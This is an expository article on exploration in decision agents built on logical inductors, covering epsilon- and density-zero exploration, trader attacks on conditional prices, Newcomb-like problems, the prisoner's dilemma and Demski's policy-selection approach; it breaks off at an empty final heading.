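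If a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p in this sense, the price of its nth sentence on day n converges to p. If the price were instead below p − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy each time. Its orders would be one of the weightings in the definition, so a fraction p of its shares would pay out in the long run. To limit its risk, the trader holds at most one share in total whose outcome it hasn't yet confirmed. It also spends only a limited number of steps each day on checking. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the trader's profit is eventually at least ε/4 per share bought, minus one dollar, which is enough to exploit the market.

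This theorem derives the price from a known frequency, but for a diagonal action we need to derive the frequency from the price, which the action's rule fixes. A diagonal action may not even meet the strict definition, because the fraction of days on which it happens might not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a looser definition, which limits how much weight a weighting can put on the sentences between day n and a much later day f(n), by which time earlier outcomes are known. They introduced it to deal with cases like the clusters, and it seems to describe diagonal actions better too.

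The restriction to continuous weightings matters because a weighting of 1 when the price is below p and 0 otherwise would pick out exactly the days on which the agent goes left. The action isn't random for anyone who can use that weighting.

### A coin, a digit and a diagonal rule

An agent that wants to go left about a tenth of the time could build a random device into its hardware, go left whenever some very late digit of π is a 7, or use the diagonal rule. The market price of "left" may be about 10 cents in all three cases, but who can predict the action differs from case to case.

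| Source | Who cannot predict the action | Who can |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal physical coin | Everyone, until the toss | Anyone who sees the result |
| A very late digit of π | Anyone without time to compute the digit, if there is no shortcut | Anyone who can compute the digit |
| The diagonal rule | The traders in the agent's own market on that day | Anyone who can compute P_n, and the same market much later |

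With the coin, no amount of computing lets a trader predict the toss, but the agent is no longer a deterministic program. The standard construction also can't include the coin's results, because it requires a program that lists all the axioms, and no program can list the results of real coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could build a logical inductor with a source of randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they don't develop the idea.

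The construction uses the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could hope to compute these digits directly. The digits are assumed to look random, but someone might find a shortcut for computing them. Traders could then learn to use it, and the action would become predictable. The digits also don't depend on the agent's market, so they are equally hard to predict for every market with the same computing power.

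The diagonal rule needs no such assumption. If a pattern in the agent's actions let a trader make unlimited profits, the market would not be a logical inductor. But the rule makes the action hard to predict only for that market's traders, and only on the day of the action. Once P_n is available, a single comparison is enough to predict the action, and the agent makes that comparison before it acts. If the market keeps running, it will eventually price "A_n = left" close to 0 or 1, because the deductive process will have worked out what the agent's program does. Another agent with a faster computer could run a copy of the market and know the action in advance.

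### Rules that make a belief come true

Reversing the comparison makes the rule self-fulfilling. Suppose the agent goes left if the price of "A_n = left" is at least one half, and otherwise goes right. At a price close to 1 it goes left, and at a price close to 0 it goes right, so traders have no reason to change either price. Different logical inductors may settle on different answers, depending on which traders have the most money early on. A wealthy trader that bids up "left" causes the agent to go left and so wins its bet.

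The price can also be exactly one half, where a continuous trader that buys above one half and sells below it does nothing. But if the price rises slightly, the agent goes left, so buyers profit and the price rises further. This middle price is therefore unstable, and a trader would need to know the exact price and have enough money to enforce it to keep the market there. The diagonal rule, by contrast, has only one price that can last, and trading pushes the market back to it from both sides.

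Agents that reason by proof face a similar choice. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that predicting its own action and deciding on it are the same thing for an agent that models itself well enough. If such an agent can prove "if I believe that I will go left, then I will go left", Löb's theorem lets it prove that it will go left. A consistent agent cannot also prove the matching statement about going right, because it would then have proofs that it goes both ways. A market can at least represent both possibilities, because more than one price for "left" is stable.

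In fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, an agent can take advantage of this. The theory represents the agent's situation by a function b, where b(x) is how likely an event is if the agent gives it probability x. A belief x is accurate if it is a fixed point of b, meaning that b(x) = x. If there are several fixed points, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose going left has utility 1, going right has utility 0.5, and the agent follows its own prediction. The beliefs "I will certainly go left" and "I will certainly go right" are both accurate, and an agent using FixDT chooses the first.

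The theory includes no method for finding these fixed points. Brouwer's theorem shows that at least one exists if b is continuous, but repeatedly replacing x by b(x) may not converge to one. Stronger conditions that guarantee convergence usually also guarantee that there is only one fixed point, which leaves the agent with nothing to choose. Some defenders of the theory would restrict the choice to stable fixed points, since an agent may be able to learn those.

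Exploration is another difficulty. Imagine someone who can do a handstand only if they are confident that they can. As long as they expect to fail, they will, and each attempt confirms the expectation. To find out that confidence works, they would have to be confident before they had any evidence for it, which FixDT would not allow. This is harder than the problem with the two bills, where a few forced days of taking the ten would show the agent what the ten is worth, whatever it believed beforehand.

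The 2026 account of goals that interprets a preference for fives as a goal also relies on self-fulfilling beliefs. It treats an agent's actions as events that happen when the agent believes they will. Its proponent concedes that some events fit this description but are not actions in the ordinary sense. The proponent also worries that if choosing amounts to being uncertain where one's own beliefs will lead, a logical inductor has less and less to choose as its beliefs settle.

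Diagonal actions are a problem for this account. A firm belief that the agent will go left makes it go right, so going left would not count as an action, even though the agent's program selects it like any other. The worry about disappearing uncertainty doesn't apply to diagonal actions, because each day's action is the subject of a new sentence, whose price on that day stays close to p however long the market has been running.

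## Exploration steps and how often to take them

Garrabrant puts the clause in front of the rule that the agent already follows. For a small number ε, such as 0.05, the program for day n becomes:

1. If P_n("A_n = 5") < ε, take the five.
2. Otherwise, if P_n("A_n = 10") < ε, take the ten.
3. Otherwise, if expected utility is higher given A_n = 5 than given A_n = 10, take the five.
4. Otherwise, take the ten.

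Lines 3 and 4 are the original agent. Lines 1 and 2 are exploration steps, and using them with a fixed ε is called epsilon-exploration. In a mature market the two prices add up to about 1, so they can't both be below ε. On an early day both might be below ε, and the agent then takes the five because line 1 comes first. An agent with more options needs a smaller ε. With thirty actions and ε = 0.05, at least one action would always have a price below 5 cents, so the agent would always explore.

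As long as the conditional expectation is higher for the five, this agent takes the ten only when the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε. Taking the ten is then a diagonal action, so the price stays close to ε and no trader can predict when the agent will do so.

### What the wealthy trader loses

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the wealthy trader sells one contract a day on "U_n > 1/2" given the ten, at the same conditional price of 3 percent as before. If the agent explores about as often as the price implies, it takes the ten on about 50 of the first 1,000 days. The contracts are void on the other 950. The trader loses 97 cents on each of the 50 days, for a total of $48.50, which goes to the traders who bought the contracts. A trader that started with $20 could not cover its bets after 20 of these days, or about 400 decisions. It would probably run out sooner, because to hold the price at 3 percent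 it must sell as many contracts as the others want to buy, and the others get richer each time the agent explores.

Over 1,000 decisions, an agent stuck on the five gets a utility of 500. An exploring agent gets about 525 while the wealthy trader still controls its choice, because it takes the ten about 50 times. Once the trader has lost its money, the agent takes the ten on all but about 50 decisions and gets about 975. It would get 1,000 if it always took the ten, so it permanently loses about 25 per 1,000 decisions by exploring.

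The lower density of the days on which the agent takes the five is at most ε. The lower density is the smallest number to which the share of fives in the first N days comes arbitrarily close infinitely often as N grows. With ε = 0.05, the share is therefore below 5.1 percent for infinitely many N, but it may be much higher for other values of N.

Garrabrant states this result without a proof, but the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues provide the steps:

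- The price of "A_n = 10" can't be clearly below ε on infinitely many days, because the agent takes the ten on those days and buyers would profit.
- "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" are either both true or both false. A logical inductor learns such relationships, so the difference between their prices tends to zero.
- The conditional price is the ratio of these two prices. Since the price of "A_n = 10" no longer falls towards zero, the ratio tends to 1. In the same way, the expected utility given the five tends to 0.5.
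- From some day on, the agent therefore takes the five only when its price is below ε. That price converges to ε, and recurring unbiasedness implies that the share of fives comes arbitrarily close to ε infinitely often.

The result is only about the lower density because, as with any diagonal action, long runs of fives remain possible.

This proof relies on a simple rule that connects the action to its payoff. If the payoff instead depends on a calculation that looks random to the market, the market has to learn from contracts that settle. Exploration at a fixed rate makes this possible too. A buyer can take one mispriced contract, wait until it settles, and then buy the next. The share of explorations converges to ε on days that are far enough apart, so a contract that earns 97 cents whenever the agent explores earns 4.85 cents on average. The buyer may have to wait a very long time between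 contracts, but the average profit per contract stays the same, so the total profit grows without limit. No logical inductor can allow this, so the wealthy trader can't hold the price at 3 percent forever.

Each A_n is a separate program, so the agent on day n learns from the exploration of earlier, simpler versions of itself. A commenter on the forum post *Musings on Exploration* argued that this makes exploration useful even for a decision an agent faces only once. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice and learn from its exploration. The reply was that such an agent would learn sooner than it appears to but would not explore any less, because the standard design still includes infinitely many exploration steps.

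### Estimates for rare actions

Even when an action's price stays above zero, an estimate conditional on a rare action is less reliable than one conditional on a common action. Dividing by a small price magnifies any error. Suppose the correct conditional price is 0.9, and the price of "the action and the outcome" is off by up to 0.0005, a twentieth of a cent:

| Price of the action | Correct price of the action and the outcome | Possible conditional prices |
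|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.899 to 0.901 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.4 to 1 |

Kosoy (2016) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, for a different model of reasoning with limited computing time. Kosoy's example is estimating the probability that the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About 6 percent of numbers of that size are prime, but this one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 22 percent. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is a fast algorithm whose squared error, averaged over many such questions, is as small as that of any other fast algorithm, up to a small error term.

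To estimate an answer given some condition, one can look for the best estimator for only the cases in which the condition holds, or estimate "the answer and the condition" and divide by an estimate of the condition. Kosoy proved that the second method also gives an optimal estimator for those cases, but the permitted error is larger by a factor of 1 divided by the probability of the condition. This factor is 20 for a condition that holds 5 percent of the time, and a million for one that holds once in a million cases.

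*Musings on Exploration* uses this result to argue that the problem with conditional estimates gets gradually worse as an action becomes rarer, and is not limited to actions of probability zero. Kosoy's theorem is about estimators, not logical inductors, but both calculate conditional estimates by dividing, so the same problem seems to apply to logical inductors.

With a fixed ε, the magnification is never much more than 1/ε, so the conditional price becomes accurate once the other prices do. If exploration becomes ever rarer, the magnification has no limit. At an exploration rate of one in a million, the action's price is about a ten-thousandth of a cent, and an error of that size could move the conditional price anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorems don't give a speed at which pricing errors shrink. The errors may not shrink faster than the exploration rate, so the agent needs the wealthy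 trader to keep losing bets.

### How quickly exploration can fade

With a fixed ε, the agent never gets closer to acting optimally than in the 975-out-of-1,000 case. It can do better with a rate ε_n that changes from day to day. Garrabrant's density-zero exploration requires the total amount of exploration to be infinite, so that a trader who always discourages a good action loses an unlimited amount. It also requires the rate to tend to zero, so that exploration takes up a vanishing share of all decisions. If actions have only short-term effects, exploring then does negligible harm to the agent's performance.

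The following table shows the expected number of explorations if the agent explored at random each day with the given probability. The last column is the long-run share of days on which it explores.

| Rate on day n | First 1,000 days | First million days | All days | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 50,000 | unlimited | 5 percent |
| 1/√n | 62 | 1,999 | unlimited | 0 |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | unlimited | 0 |
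| 2^(−n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An exploration rate of 2^(−n) on day n falls too quickly. The agent explores only once on average in its whole existence, and the expected number of explorations after day 10 is about 0.001. A wealthy trader who sells one contract a day would lose about a dollar in total on average and could then discourage the good action forever.

The rate 1/n meets both requirements. Its total grows without limit, but slowly, with each tenfold increase in the number of days adding about 2.3 explorations. If the agent loses half a unit of utility each time it explores, as it does with the two bills, it loses about 7 units over a million decisions, compared with 25,000 at a fixed rate of 0.05.

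### Betting only on powers of two

The wealthy trader can still survive the 1/n rate by choosing which days to act on. Suppose it discourages the ten only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On day 2^k the agent explores with probability 2^(−k), so the expected number of explorations across these days is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the trader sells one contract on each of these days, it expects to lose 97 cents in total. After day 1,024, the chance that the agent will ever explore on a power of two again is only about one in a thousand.

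On other days the agent can learn that the ten is better. Only 19 days between day 2 and day one million are powers of two, so the mistake hardly affects the agent's average utility. But if particularly important decisions fall on those days, the agent gets them wrong.

When exploration comes from a diagonal clause, traders can even prevent it. On day 2^k, the agent explores if the price of "A_n = 10" is below 2^(−k). A second trader can buy enough shares to keep the price just above this threshold. The shares turn out to be worthless, but each costs only about 2^(−k) dollars. If one share on each of these days is enough, the second trader spends only slightly more than a dollar in total. The agent never takes the ten on these days, and the wealthy trader loses nothing.

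Garrabrant pointed out that an attack like this works against every quickly computable rate that tends to zero. Using the powers of two also works against 1/√n, since the expected number of explorations on those days is about 2.4. If a rate falls more slowly, the trader needs a sparser set of days. It can pick a day when the rate is below 1/2, then a later day when it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The expected number of explorations on those days is then at most 1.

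### A mixture over sets of days

Garrabrant's repair is to make exploration infinite on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out, as well as on all days together. Take all infinite sets X for which a fast program can check whether a day belongs to X. Give each set a positive probability p(X), so that the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can do this by assigning probabilities to programs that provably run in polynomial time. Let X_n be 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if day n isn't in X. The exploration rate on day n is then

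ε_n = the sum of p(X) · X_n over all the sets X.

On the kth day in X, the exploration rate is at least p(X)/k. The total over all days in X is therefore at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite for any positive p(X). So a trader that discourages a good action on every day in X will keep facing exploration.

The rate also tends to zero. To show that it falls below 1 percent, for example, we can choose finitely many sets whose probabilities add up to more than 99.5 percent. The remaining sets together contribute less than 0.5 percent on any day, because X_n is never more than 1. The contribution of each chosen set shrinks to zero as k grows, so the chosen sets together also contribute less than 0.5 percent from some day on. The same argument works for any percentage.

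A simplified mixture of three sets shows the effect. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the set of all days, 1/4 to the even days and 1/4 to the powers of two, starting with day 2. Day 1,023 belongs only to the set of all days, so its rate is 0.5/1,023, or about 0.0005. Day 1,024 is also the 512th even day and the 10th power of two, so its rate is 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/512 + 0.25/10, or about 0.026, more than 50 times the rate on day 1,023.

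The agent now explores infinitely often in expectation on the powers of two, but the waits between explorations soon become enormous. The expected number of explorations on those days passes 1 on day 4, but doesn't reach 2 until day 2^31 (about two billion) or 3 until day 2^1674. With a full mixture, a set that only a complicated program can pick out might have a probability far below 1/4, and the waits would be even longer. The repair rules out a permanent mistake, but it is little help to an agent that has to learn within a realistic time.

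The mixed rate must take too long for traders to compute. If they could compute it efficiently, they could use it to pick a sparse set of days on which it has a finite sum, and the construction ensures that no such set exists. The agent can still use the rate because it doesn't have to work as quickly as the traders do.

This argument still has a gap, because traders can look at prices. The argument considers only sets that a fast program can pick out, on the grounds that all traders are efficient programs, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that seeing prices lets traders single out more subsequences than they otherwise could. For example, a trader might discourage the ten mainly on days when the market assigns exploration an especially low probability. Alex Appel's version of density-zero exploration lets the rate fall as 1/n along the weighting that describes when and how much the wealthy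 trader bets, and this weighting can depend on prices. Appel mentioned that fractional weights complicate the proof, but did not work out the details.

### When the agent learns about exploration too late

The expected counts so far were calculated as if exploration were random. A deterministic agent explores only if a price is below a threshold, so we have to prove that this happens infinitely often. In 2018 Appel found a difficulty with the obvious proof.

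A proof by contradiction would start by supposing that the agent uses the 1/n rate on some sequence of days but explores only finitely many times. After the last exploration, the price of "the agent explores" must be at least 1/n on the nth day of the sequence, since a lower price would trigger exploration. A trader could then sell one share on each of these days. It would collect at least 1/n dollars each time and never pay anything out, so its profits would grow without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

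But this works only if the trader soon finds out whether the agent explored. Until then, in some possible worlds the agent did explore and the trader owes a dollar for each share. Suppose the sequence contains every day, and the outcome of day n becomes known on day 2^n. After a million days the trader has collected about $14.39 but knows the outcomes of only the first 19 days, so it might still owe $999,981. Its possible losses have no limit, so its trades do not count as exploiting the market.

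The trader could instead wait for each share to settle before selling another. It would then sell on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/65,536 + … dollars, or about $1.81 in total. Waiting limits both its losses and its gains. When ε is fixed, waiting is harmless because the trader can earn the same profit on a later day, but under the 1/n rate the profit shrinks while it waits.

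Appel later added a note that a condition from *Logical Induction* removes this difficulty. It requires a sequence of days f(1), f(2), f(3), ... such that the agent's behaviour on day f(n) becomes known by roughly day f(n + 1), or within a fixed multiple of that time. Calculating f(n) must also take time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues use this condition, called timely feedback, in their theorem on unbiasedness for days that are far apart.

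The mixture over sets of days shows why timely feedback on part of a sequence is enough. In the example, days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 belong to a set B that a fast program can recognise. The mixed rate on the fifth day in B is at least p(B)/5, instead of 1/65,536. A trader who sells one share at a time on the days in B therefore collects at least p(B) times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. If the agent stopped exploring on B, this trader would exploit the market. So the agent explores infinitely often on B, and therefore on any set that contains B.

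The condition seems mild for an agent whose calculations always finish, because one can choose each day in B late enough for a program to work out what the agent did on the previous day in B. Appel considered the original objection correct but no longer very relevant.

Only some parts of this argument are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorems on self-referring sentences and timely feedback, and the two properties of the mixed rate follow from the short calculations above. There is only a proof sketch that a deterministic agent with this rate explores infinitely often, and it depends on timely feedback. Appel strongly expected infinite exploration even without timely feedback, along every weighting that traders can compute from prices, but had no proof. The forum posts also don't prove that the agent's choices become good on every set of days that a fast program can pick out.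 They argue only that a trader who keeps discouraging a good action on such a set will run out of money.

### Exploration in bandit problems

Bandit problems involve the same trade-off. A gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs, and each try gives information about only one machine. Under a common strategy called epsilon-greedy, the gambler picks a machine at random a fixed share ε of the time and otherwise plays the one that looks best. Like the agent with a fixed ε, this gambler keeps losing some reward to exploration. Other strategies explore less over time. *Musings on Exploration* compares density-zero exploration to a method for a wider class of problems that tries rarely used actions at a roughly logarithmic rate. Exploring at a rate of 1/n also makes the total number of exploration steps grow logarithmically. In the simplest bandit problems, each machine's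 average payoff stays the same, so what the gambler learns from one try applies to every later day. The agent with a market can't rely on this, because a trader can bet separately on the days whose numbers are powers of two. The agent therefore needs a logarithmic amount of exploration on every set of days that a fast program can pick out.

Bandit theory usually assumes that the machines the gambler didn't choose would have paid definite amounts, and compares the gambler's winnings with those amounts. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define only the reward the agent actually receives. They agree that randomising over actions can solve Garrabrant's problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. In their own construction, competing hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards, and each hypothesis needs money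 before the agent will test it. On day n, the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²).

This allowance meets the same two requirements as density-zero exploration. Each hypothesis receives an infinite total over time, while the allowances of all hypotheses on day n add up to about 1.64/n, which tends to zero. The factor 1/i² plays a similar role to p(X), but the money arrives every day, including days on which a hypothesis makes no recommendation. A hypothesis about powers of two can therefore accumulate about 0.69/i² between one power of two and the next, however far apart the two days are.

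## When others predict the agent

In the example with the two bills, the ten is worth the same whether or not anyone expects the agent to take it, so a few explorations can teach the agent its value. In many other situations, the outcome depends partly on what someone else expects the agent to do. Exploration steps work because the agent's own market can't predict them, and a predictor that knows no more than the market can't predict them either. The agent therefore learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can be very different from what happens when it takes the same action reliably. Garrabrant thought this was a larger problem than the risk of occasionally taking a disastrous action.

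### A bonus for being expected to take the five

Garrabrant's example keeps the exploring agent and changes only its utility:

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n("A_n = 5")) / 1,000

The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a bonus of up to 100 that grows with the market's price for "A_n = 5". We can ignore the division by 1,000, which only keeps the utility between 0 and 1.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A person may take either a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box ("one-boxers") usually get $1 million, but taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. In Garrabrant's version, taking the five corresponds to one-boxing, and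 the predictor is the agent's own market.

When ε is 0.01, the price of "A_n = 5" settles near 0.99 if the agent takes the five except when it explores, and near 0.01 if it takes the ten except when it explores.

| | Price of "A_n = 5" is 0.99 | Price of "A_n = 5" is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the five | 5 + 99 = 104 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Agent takes the ten | 10 + 99 = 109 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Each day's price is a fixed number that the agent can look up, and it stays the same whichever bill the agent then takes. Exploration therefore compares two numbers in the same column, and the ten is ahead by 5 in both columns. It never compares the 104 from reliably taking the five with the 11 from reliably taking the ten.

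Suppose the agent starts out taking the five. About one day in a hundred it explores the ten and gets 109 instead of 104, so its estimate for the ten becomes higher and it switches. Traders learn to expect this, the price of "A_n = 5" falls to 0.01, and the agent now gets 11. When it explores the five, it gets only 6. Its estimates for both bills have fallen by 98, so the estimate for the ten is still higher and the agent doesn't switch back. From then on, it gets 93 less per decision than it did at the start, whereas a single exploration costs it only 5.

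An agent without exploration steps might do better. The wealthy trader would hold the expected utility of the ten near zero, and because of this false belief the agent would take the five and get about 105 every day.

A defender of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, could say that the exploring agent is right, because the price is already fixed when it chooses. But this agent is evidential, and evidential reasoning usually favours one-boxing, because a person's choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. Exploration removes this evidence, because the agent learns about its less common action only on days when that action is unrelated to the prediction. Whichever theory is right about a single day, an agent that could choose its behaviour once and for all would choose the five, so it seems fair to call the result a failure.

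The problem disappears if the predictor is strong enough to foresee the explorations. Exploring the five then brings 105, exploring the ten brings 10, and the agent learns to take the five. (Garrabrant's post says that it would settle on the ten, but his reasoning leads to the five, so this is probably a slip.)

### An opponent that imitates the agent

An exploring agent can take the same action either because it has the highest expected utility or because an exploration step requires it. Garrabrant notes that the two cases may differ in more than predictability, such as in how long the action takes to compute. If anything in the environment responds to such a difference, exploration can mislead the agent.

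The prisoner's dilemma is an example with another agent. Two players each start with 1 point and decide whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. Both players end with 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector ends with 3 points and the cooperator with none.

Suppose the opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to imitate it by cooperating with probability q, where q is the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating. The agent expects 2q points if it cooperates and 1 + 2q if it defects. If it usually cooperates, q is about 0.99, and an unexpected defection brings 2.98 points instead of 1.98. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this. Both then get about 1 point. Defecting still looks better by 1 point because the agent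 treats the opponent's change of behaviour as unrelated to its own.

### A predictor with less computing power

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The forum user cousin_it presented it as an example problem in a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. In a version for logical inductors, the agent has time to compute P_n, but the predictor can compute only the prices from an earlier day, day g(n). The predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if its price for "the agent takes only the closed box" is at least 95 percent.

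The agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation and find out what is in the box before it chooses. Even so, the predictor is accurate in the long run. If the agent settles on one action, the predictor's market comes to assign that action a high probability.

Suppose again that ε is 0.01 and that the agent starts out one-boxing. The predictor gives one-boxing a probability of about 99 percent, so it fills the box every day. It can't foresee which days the agent will explore, and on those days the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The agent learns to take both, the predictor's probability for one-boxing falls to about 1 percent, and from then on the closed box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 a day, even though it knows more than the predictor and never misjudges what is in the box.

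Usually an agent loses nothing by thinking for longer before it decides. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* says this assumes that the expected utility of choosing an action now is no higher than the expected utility the agent thinks it will assign to that action later. The assumption fails if an opponent can see the commitments an agent makes now but can't work out what it will decide later, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, or if the agent has reason to expect predictable errors in its later estimates.

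### Exploring where others can see it

Abram Demski responds in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) by proposing that the agent let others foresee its exploration. The agent would then learn how its environment responds to actions it takes reliably. The most direct way to do this is to explore by a simple rule that everyone can work out.

Suppose the agent in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem takes the five on every hundredth day and the ten on all other days. The market soon learns the schedule, so on every hundredth day the price of "A_n = 5" is close to 1 and the agent gets about 105. On the other days the price is close to 0 and the agent gets about 10. Comparing the two kinds of days correctly shows that taking the five is better.

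However, the agent's own market can also predict the exploration. On day 101 the price of "A_n = 5" is almost zero, so the conditional estimate is again a ratio of two tiny prices that a wealthy trader can distort. Even an accurate estimate would not help, because the market's prices already reflect the near-zero price of "A_n = 5" that day, so taking the five would bring only 5.

The schedule also fails in games. If other players can predict the agent's action, they may exploit it. An agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gets nothing from an opponent who defects, so it learns to defect. In the comments, Demski added that such an agent could find good fixed actions but would not learn when to randomise.

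### Policies instead of actions

Demski proposes exploring over policies to deal with exploitation. The agent then tests a way of responding to the other player, rather than an action such as "cooperate" or "defect". In a game where both players move at once, a policy can be a rule that turns the agent's prediction of the other player into a probability of cooperating.

His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player's cooperation. If the margin is 5 percentage points and NicerBot expects the opponent to cooperate with 60 percent probability, it cooperates with 65 percent probability, using a diagonal action in place of a coin flip. An opponent who cooperates 10 percentage points more often loses 0.1 points by doing so and gains 0.2 points from NicerBot's increased cooperation. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating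 95 percent of the time, at which point NicerBot always cooperates.

Without the margin, two players who copy each other could remain at any level of cooperation, including zero. The margin makes each of two NicerBots cooperate more than it expects the other to, so they can only settle at full cooperation. Against a player who always defects, NicerBot scores only 0.05 points per game less than it would by always defecting. A commenter pointed out that NicerBot is hard to exploit even if it is perfectly predictable, because an opponent has to convince it that they will cooperate to gain much from it.

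If the agent sometimes adopts NicerBot as an exploration, and other players can predict this, they have a reason to cooperate. The agent learns that NicerBot does well and begins to use it even when it isn't exploring.

Demski saw two problems with this account. First, NicerBot is itself an imitator, and an exploring agent with a logical inductor learns to defect against it, so many opponents would not cooperate. Second, opponents who look further ahead than a single game might defect against NicerBot until the agent tries something more generous.

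For example, suppose an opponent always defects when the agent uses NicerBot with a margin of 5 percentage points, but cooperates 60 percent of the time when the margin is 40 percentage points. The agent gets 0.95 points with the small margin and 1.2 with the large one, so it learns to use the large one. The opponent then gets 2.4 points per game, instead of the 2 it would get if both always cooperated. To teach the agent this, the opponent has to accept 1.1 points instead of a possible 2.05 whenever the agent tries the small margin, which is worthwhile for the opponent if the game goes on for long enough. Exploring over policies doesn't prevent this, because the agent learns correctly how this opponent responds to each policy.

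Another commenter on Demski's post described policies as ways of making or cutting logical links. A policy that computes something and responds to it links the agent's action to that thing. The chicken rule and ordinary exploration cut every link they can, including useful ones that let a partner in a prisoner's dilemma predict the agent's action. The agent should cut the link in other games, such as those its opponent wins by guessing its move. An agent that predictably chooses a policy can either make or cut links, because the policy's actions may be easy or hard to predict.

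### One market chooses and a later one acts

The agent still needs a way to explore that its own market can't foresee but other players can. Demski's solution is to run the same market for two different lengths of time. He develops it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Choose a function f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. On day n, the agent then does the following:

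1. It runs its market up to day f(n).
2. It usually chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, conditional on that policy being its choice, according to the prices of day f(n). Occasionally it explores by choosing a policy at random. The exploration clause is diagonal against the early market.
3. It runs the market up to day n, gives the resulting prices to the policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

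The early market can't predict the exploration, so its conditional estimates remain reliable. Anyone who runs the market well beyond day f(n) can see which policy the agent has chosen, even if the agent was exploring.

In Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem, the bonus depends on the price on day n. When exploration selects the policy "take the five", the market has had time by day n to compute this, so the price of "A_n = 5" is close to 1 and the agent gets about 105. When exploration selects "take the ten", the price is close to 0 and the agent gets about 10. The early market learns to choose the five. If it explores the ten 1 percent of the time, the agent gets about 104 on average, compared with about 11 for the original agent.

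In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent does well if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), because the predictor can then work out the agent's policy and respond to it. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever it assigns a probability of at least 95 percent to one-boxing, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95 percent of the time. An agent that one-boxes 96 percent of the time gets $1,000,040 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always one-box, because one-boxing one percentage point less often loses it $10,000 and gains it only $10. Demski compares this design with asymptotic decision theory, which also handles Agent Simulates Predictor but does badly in games.

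Choosing early can also lead an agent to refuse someone who predicts it. Suppose a blackmailer sends a letter demanding money only when exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, an evidential agent has a reason to pay, because paying would mean that there was no disaster. The two-stage agent learns to refuse because its early market compares whole policies, and a policy of paying doesn't change the chance of disaster. If disasters happen 1 percent of the time, an agent with that policy gets the letter in the other 99 percent of cases and pays each time.

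Sentences about day n may be too long for the early market to price. Demski therefore has it estimate how well a policy does on an unspecified day x with f(x) equal to the current market day, and leaves the policy to look up facts about the actual day. If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, the market of day 20 chooses the policy for all days from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151.

The list of policies also has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. If the market's estimates are poor for most policies, the policy with the highest estimate is probably overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find all the policies near the top and bet that they will do worse than expected, which corrects their prices. Demski thought some rate of growth would probably work but did not calculate one.

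### Why early proofs are not enough

Demski thinks an agent that reasons by proof can't do the same thing by running a short search for proofs and then a long one. His reason again involves Löb's theorem.

In his example, the predictor, traditionally named Omega, searches for a proof that the agent will one-box. Omega's proof system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, is stronger than the agent's, but Omega has much less time. If the agent stopped thinking very early, it could reason that one-boxing now would give Omega a short proof to find, and that it would then get the million. It would find no proof of a better outcome, so it would one-box. But the agent should not always stop so early, because it needs the extra time in other problems.

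To choose between stopping and thinking for longer, the agent would have to prove, within the same limit on proof length, that it is still early enough for Omega to foresee its action and that Omega's short proofs lead to no false conclusions. Without the second proof, the agent can't rule out getting both a full closed box and the open one. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very hard to keep the second proof short. By the time the agent can complete it, it is probably too late for Omega to predict the agent's action.

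A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system within limits without such a proof, if the system's conclusions keep turning out to be true. Demski therefore expects that there is often a period when the early market already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still follow the early market. This seems plausible, but he calls it only "quite likely" and gives no proof.

### How early is too early

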